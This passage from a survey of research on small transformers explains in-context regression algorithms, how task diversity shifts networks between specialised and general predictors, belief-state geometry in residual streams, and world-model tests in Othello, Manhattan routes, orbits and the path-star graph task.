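where σ² is the variance of the starting coordinates. The average of a·x² is then 1/5. Large coordinates dominate the loss and need small steps, which are much too small for typical coordinates.

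The failure disappears if each starting vector has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to c or −c. The correct step size is then always 1/c², and the layer's predictions approach the true values as the context grows. The failure also doesn't occur in ordinary regression with normally distributed inputs. Each example there has a new, independent input, so the average of the squared inputs is nearly the same in every long prompt, and a single step size works.

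Zheng and colleagues also examined sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates the symmetry condition. Training on these sequences doesn't lead to plain gradient descent. They could obtain plain gradient descent by blocking updates to all off-diagonal weights, but without this restriction their simulations produced something closer to preconditioned gradient descent. So even in the simplest architecture, the data determine whether the model learns plain gradient descent and whether that algorithm predicts well. The proofs don't extend to deeper networks or to softmax attention.

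### Faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers learn a method more like Newton's. Least squares requires the inverse of a matrix S, which is built from the example inputs. The iterative version of Newton's method improves an estimate M of this inverse by the rule

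M_new = 2M − M·S·M.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, S is 5 and its inverse is 0.2. If M starts at 0.1, its next values are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying each of these by 10 gives a fitted coefficient, and multiplying that coefficient by 4 gives a prediction.

| Estimate | Prediction by gradient descent | Prediction by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.97 |
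| 5 | 7.75 | 8.00 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error with each step. Newton's method squares the relative error, which goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. The difference matters most when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent needs steps in proportion to this imbalance, whereas the number Newton's method needs grows only with its logarithm.

Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on linear regression and read out a prediction after each layer. In the middle layers, each layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient steps. The transformers also worked on unbalanced inputs, as Newton's method does. In LSTMs, the predictions didn't improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run Newton's method with one layer per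 iteration plus a fixed number of extra layers.

This rules out plain gradient descent as an account of these networks, but it doesn't contradict von Oswald and colleagues, whose deeper networks also learned a faster method. The two methods also aren't sharply distinct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can match the speed of Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. Their own comparison relies on the predictions at each layer, and other procedures that converge equally fast could produce similar predictions.

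### Signs of other solvers

A network that had learned a general least-squares method should also work on unfamiliar outputs, because the convergence rate of gradient descent or Newton's method depends on the inputs, and doubling every output in the prompt just doubles the prediction. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested this with a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. When the inputs stayed similar to those in training but the distribution of the outputs changed, the transformer's accuracy fell sharply, while gradient descent remained reliable. A badly tuned step size can't explain this failure, because the best step size doesn't depend on the outputs. The transformer had apparently learned a method that worked only for outputs like those in its training data.

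Attacks on the prompt provide similar evidence. If a transformer and a classical algorithm computed the same function, a change to the examples that misled one should also mislead the other. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such attacks transfer poorly between transformers and classical methods. They also transfer poorly between transformers that differ only in their random starting weights, so networks trained in the same way may not all learn the same function.

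A transformer may not need to iterate. For a rule with a single coefficient, least squares takes one division, such as 10/5 for the sequence 1, 2, 4. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes weights that produce this exact solution with masked linear attention, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), the division comes from layer normalisation, a standard component that divides a vector by the spread of its entries. The researchers trained a small transformer to output the least-squares answer, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. In some runs, the network relied mainly on the division by layer normalisation, but this didn't account for all of its accuracy, and the researchers concluded that another mechanism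 was improving the fit.

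## Experiments on small transformers: recalling known tasks or learning new ones

Von Oswald and colleagues sampled a new rule for every training sequence. If the training data come from a limited set of rules, a network can learn the set and infer from each prompt which rule applies. This method gives a lower loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones. Several groups have varied the number of training tasks to find out which method a transformer learns.

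### Two reference predictors

In these experiments, the researchers choose a broad family of tasks, such as all linear rules with normally distributed coefficients, and draw a fixed number of training tasks from it. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks with fresh data and noise. The researchers then test the network on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same family. They compare its predictions with those of a specialised Bayesian predictor, which averages over only the training tasks, and a general one, which averages over the whole family.

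The two predictors give different answers to the earlier prompt, which has a single example with input 2 and output 5 from the rule y = w·x plus noise. With the same normal prior as before, the general predictor estimates w as 2 and predicts 6 for an input of 3. If the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, the specialised predictor gives w = 3 a probability of 0.98, estimates w as 2.96 and predicts 8.9 for the same input. On a new task with w = 2.5, more examples would bring the general predictor's estimate to 2.5 and the specialised predictor's to 3.

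The specialised predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, which contains only the tasks it stores. A network that behaves like the general predictor therefore has a higher training loss than necessary. Many papers call the two predictors "memorising" and "generalising". Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, consider "memorising" misleading, because the specialised predictor stores the tasks, not the training sequences, and predicts well on new sequences from those tasks.

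### How many tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers on noisy linear regression with eight coefficients and up to 16 examples per prompt. They varied the number of training tasks but kept the total number of sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely followed the specialised predictor's, so it did well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards the general predictor, which here is ridge regression, a form of regularised least squares. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new tasks as well as ridge regression, while the specialised predictor did much worse on them.

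The researchers then trained on two and four times as many sequences from the same tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the network more like the specialised predictor. With 32,768 or more, the extra data made it more like ridge regression, even though it contained no new tasks. They define the threshold for learning new tasks as the number of tasks at which this effect reverses. For a smaller four-layer network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

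The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network can't have succeeded just because every new task was close to one it had trained on.

Xie and colleagues' account, in which a model recognises a concept from its training data, fits only the networks trained on few tasks in these experiments. The networks trained on many tasks solved problems outside the training set by departing from the predictor that minimises the training loss.

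### Four algorithms in one network

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used sequences of symbols instead of regression problems in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Each training task was a Markov chain, in which a table gives the probability of each possible next symbol based on the current one. They trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten symbols, and compared the transformers' predictions with those of four algorithms.

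Two of the algorithms infer the next symbol from the context alone. Given the sequence ABABA, with only two possible symbols, unigram inference gives B a probability of 2/5, its share of the symbols so far. Bigram inference counts the symbols that followed the earlier As, which were B both times. It adds one to each symbol's count, so B gets a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4. The other two algorithms, unigram retrieval and bigram retrieval, use the same kinds of statistics to identify which training chains fit the context, then average those chains' predictions.

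The researchers shuffled the context to test whether a network relied on the order of the symbols. They tested for retrieval by giving the network sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an unrelated set of chains. The dominant algorithm depended on the number of chains and the length of training. Once there were more than about 64 chains, the error on new chains fell abruptly to nearly the error on training chains.

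This ability could later fade, an effect researchers call transience. With 128 chains, the error on both training chains and new ones dropped after about 600 steps, and then the error on new chains rose. Bigram inference had come to dominate the network's predictions, but bigram retrieval, which has a lower loss on the training chains, was slowly replacing it.

A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from training chains, but the same weights also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise. This is stronger evidence than the fit that the networks combine these algorithms, though the average could match their predictions even if they don't run four separate procedures. Park and colleagues also report preliminary evidence from inside the networks. They could reconstruct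 the training chains' tables from feed-forward neurons when the network behaved like a retrieval algorithm, but not when it behaved like bigram inference.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), one change to training sped up a memorising solution without affecting a generalising one, and another delayed the generalising solution without affecting the memorising one. This suggests that the two develop at least partly independently. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that one strategy can help another develop, so strategies don't always compete. On that paper's task, the network ended up combining stored knowledge with use of the context.

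### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict when each strategy would appear. They used three kinds of task: drawing balls from an urn with unknown proportions, linear regression, and classifying items from labelled examples. In their model, a network's prediction is a weighted average of the specialised and general predictors. The log odds of the specialised predictor are

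η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_S^β − K_G^β),

and its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). For example, η = −2 gives it a weight of 0.12, and η = 2 gives it 0.88.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the specialised predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the general predictor's. The first term grows at a slowing rate during training because the researchers assume that the loss falls as a power law. K_S and K_G are the complexities of the specialised and general predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The specialised predictor needs a list of the training tasks, so its complexity rises with their number. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and favours the general predictor. Later, the specialised predictor's lower loss can outweigh it.

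For each set of experimental conditions, the researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using the network's predictions at some checkpoints from 11 training runs. The model also predicted the network's behaviour at checkpoints not used for fitting. Across 72 comparisons with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, it explained 97% of the variance in the regression predictions on average and matched 92% of the classifications. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

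The model also predicts when a network will switch from the general to the specialised predictor. Setting η to zero gives

N* = [ln 2 · (K_S^β − K_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time to the switch. In the urn experiments, this time did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured times differed from the prediction.

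This is a good fit for a model with three free parameters, but the researchers estimated those parameters from the behaviour they wanted to explain. The fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors account for most of the behaviour. A program's compressed size may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for a transformer to learn, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

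Cagnetta and Christensen derive the timing for the urn task without fitting any parameters. In their version, each document consists of T tokens from a vocabulary of K, all drawn from one of D topics, and each topic has its own token frequencies. The general predictor adds one to each token's count:

p(token) = (count + 1)/(t + K),

where t is the number of tokens seen so far in the document. The specialised predictor has to learn D(K − 1) frequencies. They prove that even a learner that makes perfect use of N training documents has an average extra loss of about D(K − 1)/(2NT) compared with the specialised predictor. Specialisation therefore begins when the number of training tokens, NT, reaches about DK. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32, DK is 16,384, the number of tokens in 128 documents of 128 tokens each.

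The amount of data needed to learn the general predictor depends on K and T but not on the number of topics. When there are many topics, a network can therefore learn the general predictor long before it has enough data to specialise. One-block transformers closely matched both predictions for several vocabulary sizes and numbers of topics. According to this theory, enough data always leads to specialisation unless the network's size or training budget prevents it.

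### Comparisons when every source is new

Feder and Urbanke removed the conflict between the two predictors by drawing new source parameters for every training sequence. They specified the family of sources and the prior completely, so they could calculate the exact Bayesian predictor and compare its loss with the transformer's on the same test sequences.

Small transformers matched this predictor most easily when the tokens showed the structure of the source directly. In a harder source, each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently, and the table that assigned tokens to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers were 0.143 and 0.134 bits higher in two runs, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored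 the pairs, which was 0.124 bits higher. Eight-layer transformers were only 0.040 bits higher, so they had learned to use the hidden structure. They had also trained on more sequences, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and training.

The researchers also tested the transformers on sources outside the training family. After one network had learned a fixed table of 64 tokens and pairs, they shuffled the token labels. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes the old table has a high loss however long the sequence is, because it can't represent the new pattern. In one version, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309. The transformer therefore failed in the same way, because of the assumptions built into its training data.

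Another test measured how much the networks gained from using what had followed a token earlier in the sequence. The researchers trained a second transformer on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn only token frequencies. In one condition, using token order lowered the loss by 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformer. When order carried no information, using it slightly raised the loss of both.

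These tests show that transformers can closely approximate an exact Bayesian predictor, including on some unfamiliar sources. But the sources had at most 64 symbols, and the networks had at most 26 million parameters.

### Capacity, training time and simplicity

Limited capacity partly explains why the networks depart from the specialised predictor. Larger networks can store more tasks, so they can keep using that predictor when trained on more of them. When Raventós and colleagues enlarged their smaller network, it needed more tasks before it learned to solve new ones, although widening their larger network had no effect. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many chains.

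But a network that stored the training tasks imprecisely would behave differently. Raventós and colleagues blurred the specialised predictor by replacing each training task with a spread of similar tasks, and chose the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on those tasks than the blurred predictor.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the result either. With 32,768 tasks, the standard run contained about 3,900 sequences per task, or 62,500 examples, enough for an ideal learner to estimate the task's eight coefficients very accurately.

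The role of training time is less clear. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long, the threshold stayed the same. They claim that networks trained on many tasks only become more general with further training. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, because such networks still drifted slowly towards the specialised predictor in the urn experiments. The two groups used different tasks, and no finite run can distinguish a network that will never specialise from one that will specialise much later.

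A preference for simple solutions would explain why networks learn the general predictor first, even though it has a higher loss on the training tasks. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered Raventós and colleagues' threshold, though it also made the networks less accurate. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory suggests that networks prefer the general predictor in the urn task because it has fewer parameters to estimate when there are many topics, so it takes less data to learn.

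The experiments don't isolate simplicity as a cause, because adding tasks makes the specialised predictor more complex, harder to store and slower to learn, and also reduces its advantage in loss. Most plausibly, simplicity determines which predictor appears first, and capacity and training time determine whether the other replaces it.

### Why matching predictions don't reveal a prior

Raventós and colleagues called the general solution "non-Bayesian" because it isn't the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the same behaviour is Bayesian if the prior covers the whole family of tasks and the learner prefers simple solutions. Both descriptions are consistent, so "the network is Bayesian" is testable only if researchers fix the prior before seeing the results. Feder and Urbanke fixed the prior in advance, but they add that agreement in loss doesn't show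 that a network computes a posterior (the probabilities of the possible sources given the context).

As with the two coins earlier, a network can make the exact Bayesian prediction for an urn from counts. It adds one to each count and doesn't need to represent any of the possible urns.

Different posteriors can also lead to the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a regression example in which the rule has two coefficients and the prompt contains one example, with inputs (1, 1) and output 1. Two priors give the same average estimate of the coefficients, (0.5, 0.5), and so the same average prediction of 0 for the inputs (1, −1). But the likely outputs form a single cluster around 0 under one prior and two clusters, one on each side of 0, under the other. Comparing average predictions, as researchers often do in regression experiments,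 can't distinguish these two cases.

Aswadi and colleagues therefore tried to recover the whole posterior from a network's output. They had the network continue a prompt many times, feeding its own output back in, and estimated the task from each completed sequence. The distribution of these estimates approximates the posterior implied by the network's predictions. Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior. For a network trained on coins with every bias equally likely, both the prior and the posterior were close to the correct ones.

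The researchers then applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains. With few training tasks, the implied priors matched the training tasks. As the number of tasks rose, the implied posteriors moved towards those of the general predictor. At intermediate numbers, they came close to the general predictor's during training and later moved back. But on regression prompts from new tasks, a network trained on eight tasks matched neither reference posterior. The network may really have departed from both, or the method may have failed. The method requires conditions that the researchers couldn't verify, such as that reordering a long generated sequence hardly changes its probability.

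Even where the method works, it doesn't show that the network represents a posterior. In the coin experiment, one prompt had 5 ones and 27 zeros. A program that stores only these two counts could give the next toss a 6/34 probability of being a one, draw a toss, update the counts and repeat. The proportion of ones in its long continuations would follow the correct posterior exactly.

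## Experiments on small transformers: recovering the process behind the data

Other researchers have looked in a network's activations for a representation of the source of its data, because matching predictions can't show that the network has one. Their experiments test a claim that Ilya Sutskever made in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that a model trained to predict human text could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He argued that a model has to infer the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's behaviour to predict what they write, and that it could then predict what a person far more able than anyone in the data would do.

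Sutskever claimed that accurate prediction requires a representation of whatever produced the text, and that this representation will work in cases the text never covered. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated their data with hidden Markov models, so they knew the exact process behind it. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after the token each emits, and it cycles through them in that order.

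A predictor receives only the tokens, which may not determine the process's hidden state. Its belief state is the set of probabilities it should assign to the hidden states, given the context. Before any tokens arrive, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0.

| State before the token | Probability | Chance of emitting 0 | Product | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
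| Zero | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | One |
| One | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Random |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives the new belief state, 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Zero. The next token is therefore 1 with probability 2/3. This is the Bayesian predictor's rule, except that here the hidden state changes with every token.

Belief states contain more information than next-token predictions do. After the context 01, the process must be in Random, so 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. After the context 10, the process is equally likely to be in Zero or One, so the same is true. But if the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after it must be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100). A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish 01 from 10, so it could not get both of these later predictions right.

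The same reasoning applies to any later point in a sequence, so a belief state has to preserve every difference that could affect a prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the context that is as useful as the whole context for predicting the future.

A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep the full belief state in its running summary, according to an earlier theorem. Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can access earlier tokens through attention, so it could discard information at one position and recompute it at the next.

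### A fractal in the residual stream

Three probabilities that add up to one specify a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The belief states of the 0, 1, random process are only a few points in this triangle. Another process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal. Each token's update squeezes the whole set of possible beliefs into a smaller region of the triangle, and repeated updates produce copies within copies. Researchers can compute the exact shape from the theory before training a network.

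Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64-dimensional final residual stream for every possible input. They then used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of these activations that matched the correct belief states. The resulting projection closely resembled the predicted fractal.

Linear regression in 64 dimensions can find patterns that mean little, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The researchers also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which preserved the fractal but broke its link to the inputs. The regression then placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

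The Mess3 result alone doesn't show that the network stores information about the distant future, because each Mess3 belief state has its own next-token prediction. Any network that predicted Mess3 well would need equivalent information at its output, though not necessarily in a linear arrangement. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

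In this second network, the belief state was spread across layers, so the regression recovered it only when it used the residual stream from all the layers together. The last layer only has to predict the next token, so by that point the network can have dropped any distinctions that don't affect that prediction.

These results are strong evidence about what the activations contain, but weaker evidence about the algorithm. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use the beliefs to calculate new ones. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) suggests that transformers don't follow the calculation in the table step by step. In networks trained on Mess3, the activations just after attention formed a different fractal, and only the final output matched the belief states. The exact update handles tokens one at a time, multiplying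 and rescaling. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once, giving less weight to distant ones, and the rest of the network turns this sum into the correct belief state.

The data also limit how much of the "underlying reality" any predictor could recover, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the smallest of these models, which may not be the one that produced the data.

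### Several hidden processes at once

The processes in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Ordinary text depends on many things, and a belief state covering all of them would be far too large for a residual stream. Two processes with three states each have nine joint states, and a belief about them takes eight numbers, since the nine probabilities sum to one. If the two beliefs are independent, a predictor can store them separately with two numbers each. For five such processes, storing the beliefs separately takes 10 numbers instead of the 242 needed for the joint belief.

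In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five independent processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The directions used for different processes were nearly perpendicular. Networks more than wide enough to hold the joint representation gave similar results.

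The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Each token now gives information about either all five processes or none, and nothing marks which tokens are random. Beliefs about the five processes therefore become linked, so storing them separately makes predictions worse. At every noise level, the networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Any further dimensions came later, and with little noise the networks kept the separate beliefs throughout training. In the experiments on recalling and learning tasks, networks also often found a simple solution before a more accurate one.

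*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for two processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered both beliefs almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Factoring makes it more plausible that belief states could fit into a large language model. However, nobody can calculate the correct belief states for English, so researchers can't run the same test there.

### The board inside an Othello network

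Earlier evidence of the same kind came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over their opponent's discs. In work first circulated in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts listed only the squares played, but a nonlinear probe could read the contents of the board from the network's activations. Linear probes did much worse. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes also worked if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

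Both groups also altered the activations that represented a square, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This shows that the network uses the information about the board in its predictions, but not how it works out the board or whether it looks ahead. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that describes an Othello network's internal computations as a "bag of heuristics". A large set of local rules could track the board well enough to pass the intervention test and still fail in unusual positions.

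### Valid directions from an impossible map

Researchers often test a game network by checking whether its most probable next move is legal. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), showed that passing this test can be weak evidence that a network has learned the game. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before the difference between them affects which moves are legal.

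The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. In these tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in the continuation a probability above 1%. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is possible from only one of those states, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

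The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They based the journeys on records of real taxi rides but generated the routes. One dataset used the shortest routes, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks. The networks had either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters.

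| Training routes | Top prediction is a valid turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations accepted from the same state | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | ~100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

On new journeys, at least 96% of the routes the networks generated were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. But the networks' directions didn't fit any possible map of Manhattan. When the researchers drew a map from the routes generated by the network trained on random walks, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was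 much closer to the real one.

Some of the low scores in the table reflect the training data. A network trained on shortest routes should give almost no probability to a street that leads the wrong way, but the tests count that street as a valid continuation. When street lengths are altered, the route so far is also evidence about which streets are slow, so a perfect predictor might continue differently from the same place after different routes. Neither explanation applies to the random walks, yet the network trained on those still treated the same state inconsistently half the time.

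The networks' behaviour on detours doesn't depend on these scores. The researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with other valid ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns at random reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The average sequence in its training data had about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate only about a third of routes would include a detour. A single detour apparently made the network fail in most cases. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns.

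The same pattern appeared in Othello. Li and colleagues had trained one network on championship games and another on artificially generated games. The network trained on artificial games did well on the new tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the championship network failed at once. In both domains, networks learned a more consistent model of the world when their training data covered more of it.

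### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a different task. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for other kinds of motion. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and assigned each interval a token. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

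They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. When they supplied 1% of the true forces along orbits in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they searched for a simple formula that fitted its predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas didn't depend on distance at all. When the predictions came instead from a simple method with access to the true positions, velocities and masses, the search returned Newton's law every time.

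In the larger test, the researchers supplied two force values for each orbit, so the network only had to learn how force changes with distance. Without those values, the test would have been unfair, because the force also depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects the orbit of a light planet. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got nearly the same result. The five formulas are weaker evidence for their further claim that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, because a search fitted to inaccurate predictions can return almost any formula.

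In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to the tokens. The network starts with unrelated random vectors for neighbouring intervals, so it has to learn from the data that they are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear readout recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit read out this way was a blurred cloud of points, from which a network could hardly calculate accurate distances, let alone forces.

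Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up when the networks generated long orbits. With a context of 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, and Newton's law then gives the next position, but two are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape alone.

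This is good evidence that the form of the input and the length of the context affect what a network represents, but it doesn't show that the networks had learned Newton's law in a form they could apply elsewhere. The force on a planet is proportional to its change in velocity, which is roughly the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one. A network that receives two positions and predicts the third therefore has what a linear probe needs to estimate the force, even if it never calculates the force. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. They also used squared error instead of next-token prediction and simplified the original data.

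### Why low loss doesn't guarantee transfer

A probe shows that someone can decode information from a network, and an intervention can show that the network uses that information for its predictions. Testing whether what the network learned transfers requires a new problem. A probe could find the taxi's location in the taxi networks, but most of those networks failed after a detour. The Othello interventions show only that the network uses the decoded information to predict moves.

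When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output the full board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. A transformer can reread the list of moves at each turn, so at any one position it may need only enough of the board to predict the next move. This could explain the errors, which seem to conflict with the argument that a predictor has to preserve every difference that could matter later.

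In their taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the rules of such a world if and only if it correctly identifies which tokens can follow each valid sequence. A low average loss is a much weaker condition, because it doesn't depend on sequences that never occur in training, such as detours in a dataset of shortest routes. A model can also achieve a low loss on the orbit of a single planet by representing either ellipses or forces, although only the forces can be extended to three stars pulling on one another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks with long contexts represented ellipses and predicted more accurately than those that represented forces.

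So the next-token objective can reward a representation of the source without rewarding the one that generalises best. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Pretraining can still help a lot with some new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which player had more discs on an Othello board. A network that started from random weights was 75% accurate, and one that had first learned to predict moves was 96% accurate. Pretraining may have helped here because legal moves in Othello depend on who owns the discs, so the network had already learned something close to what the new task required. In the orbit experiment, the network could predict an orbit without calculating a force.

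## Experiments on small transformers: search in graphs and games

The taxi networks could find short routes for new journeys, but some sequences are harder to predict because the right first token depends on where the sequence ends. Critics of next-token prediction doubt that it can teach a model to look that far ahead. Their best-known argument is about generation, but they also have a less familiar one about training.

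### Errors that compound

A common criticism is that errors accumulate during generation. At 99% accuracy per token, 100 tokens are all correct only 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and the model can't repair them. Keeping that chance at 37% over 1,000 tokens would require 99.9% accuracy per token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this describes a model that fails to carry out a plan, not one that never learned it. If the model is 99% accurate at each step, a surrounding program could check its output, go back to the first mistake and try another token. But they argue that teacher forcing may never produce an accurate predictor, in which case no checking program can recover the plan.

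### The path-star task

Their test case is the graph task described earlier, which they call path-star. Suppose two arms leave node 5:

5 → 8 → 2 → 7 → 4
5 → 3 → 9 → 1 → 6

The prompt lists the eight edges in random order and then names the start, 5, and the goal, 4. The model must write 5, 8, 2, 7, 4.

Under teacher forcing, the model can use the Clever Hans shortcut to predict 2, 7 and 4 by looking up each node from the one before it. It can't predict 8 this way because two edges leave node 5. To choose between them, the model has to trace the arm back from 4 to 7 to 2 to 8, or compare the ends of both arms. A model that guesses the arm and looks up the other nodes has a loss of only one bit per path.

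Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this last bit is very hard to remove. Tracing back from 4 to 8 takes three lookups in a row. If the network could perform any of ten operations at each lookup, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a combination with two correct operations would usually do no better than one with none. Learning to predict 7 and 2, which lie on the way back from the goal, could have helped the network learn the lookups separately if it did not already predict each of these nodes from the one before it. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn the first step grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

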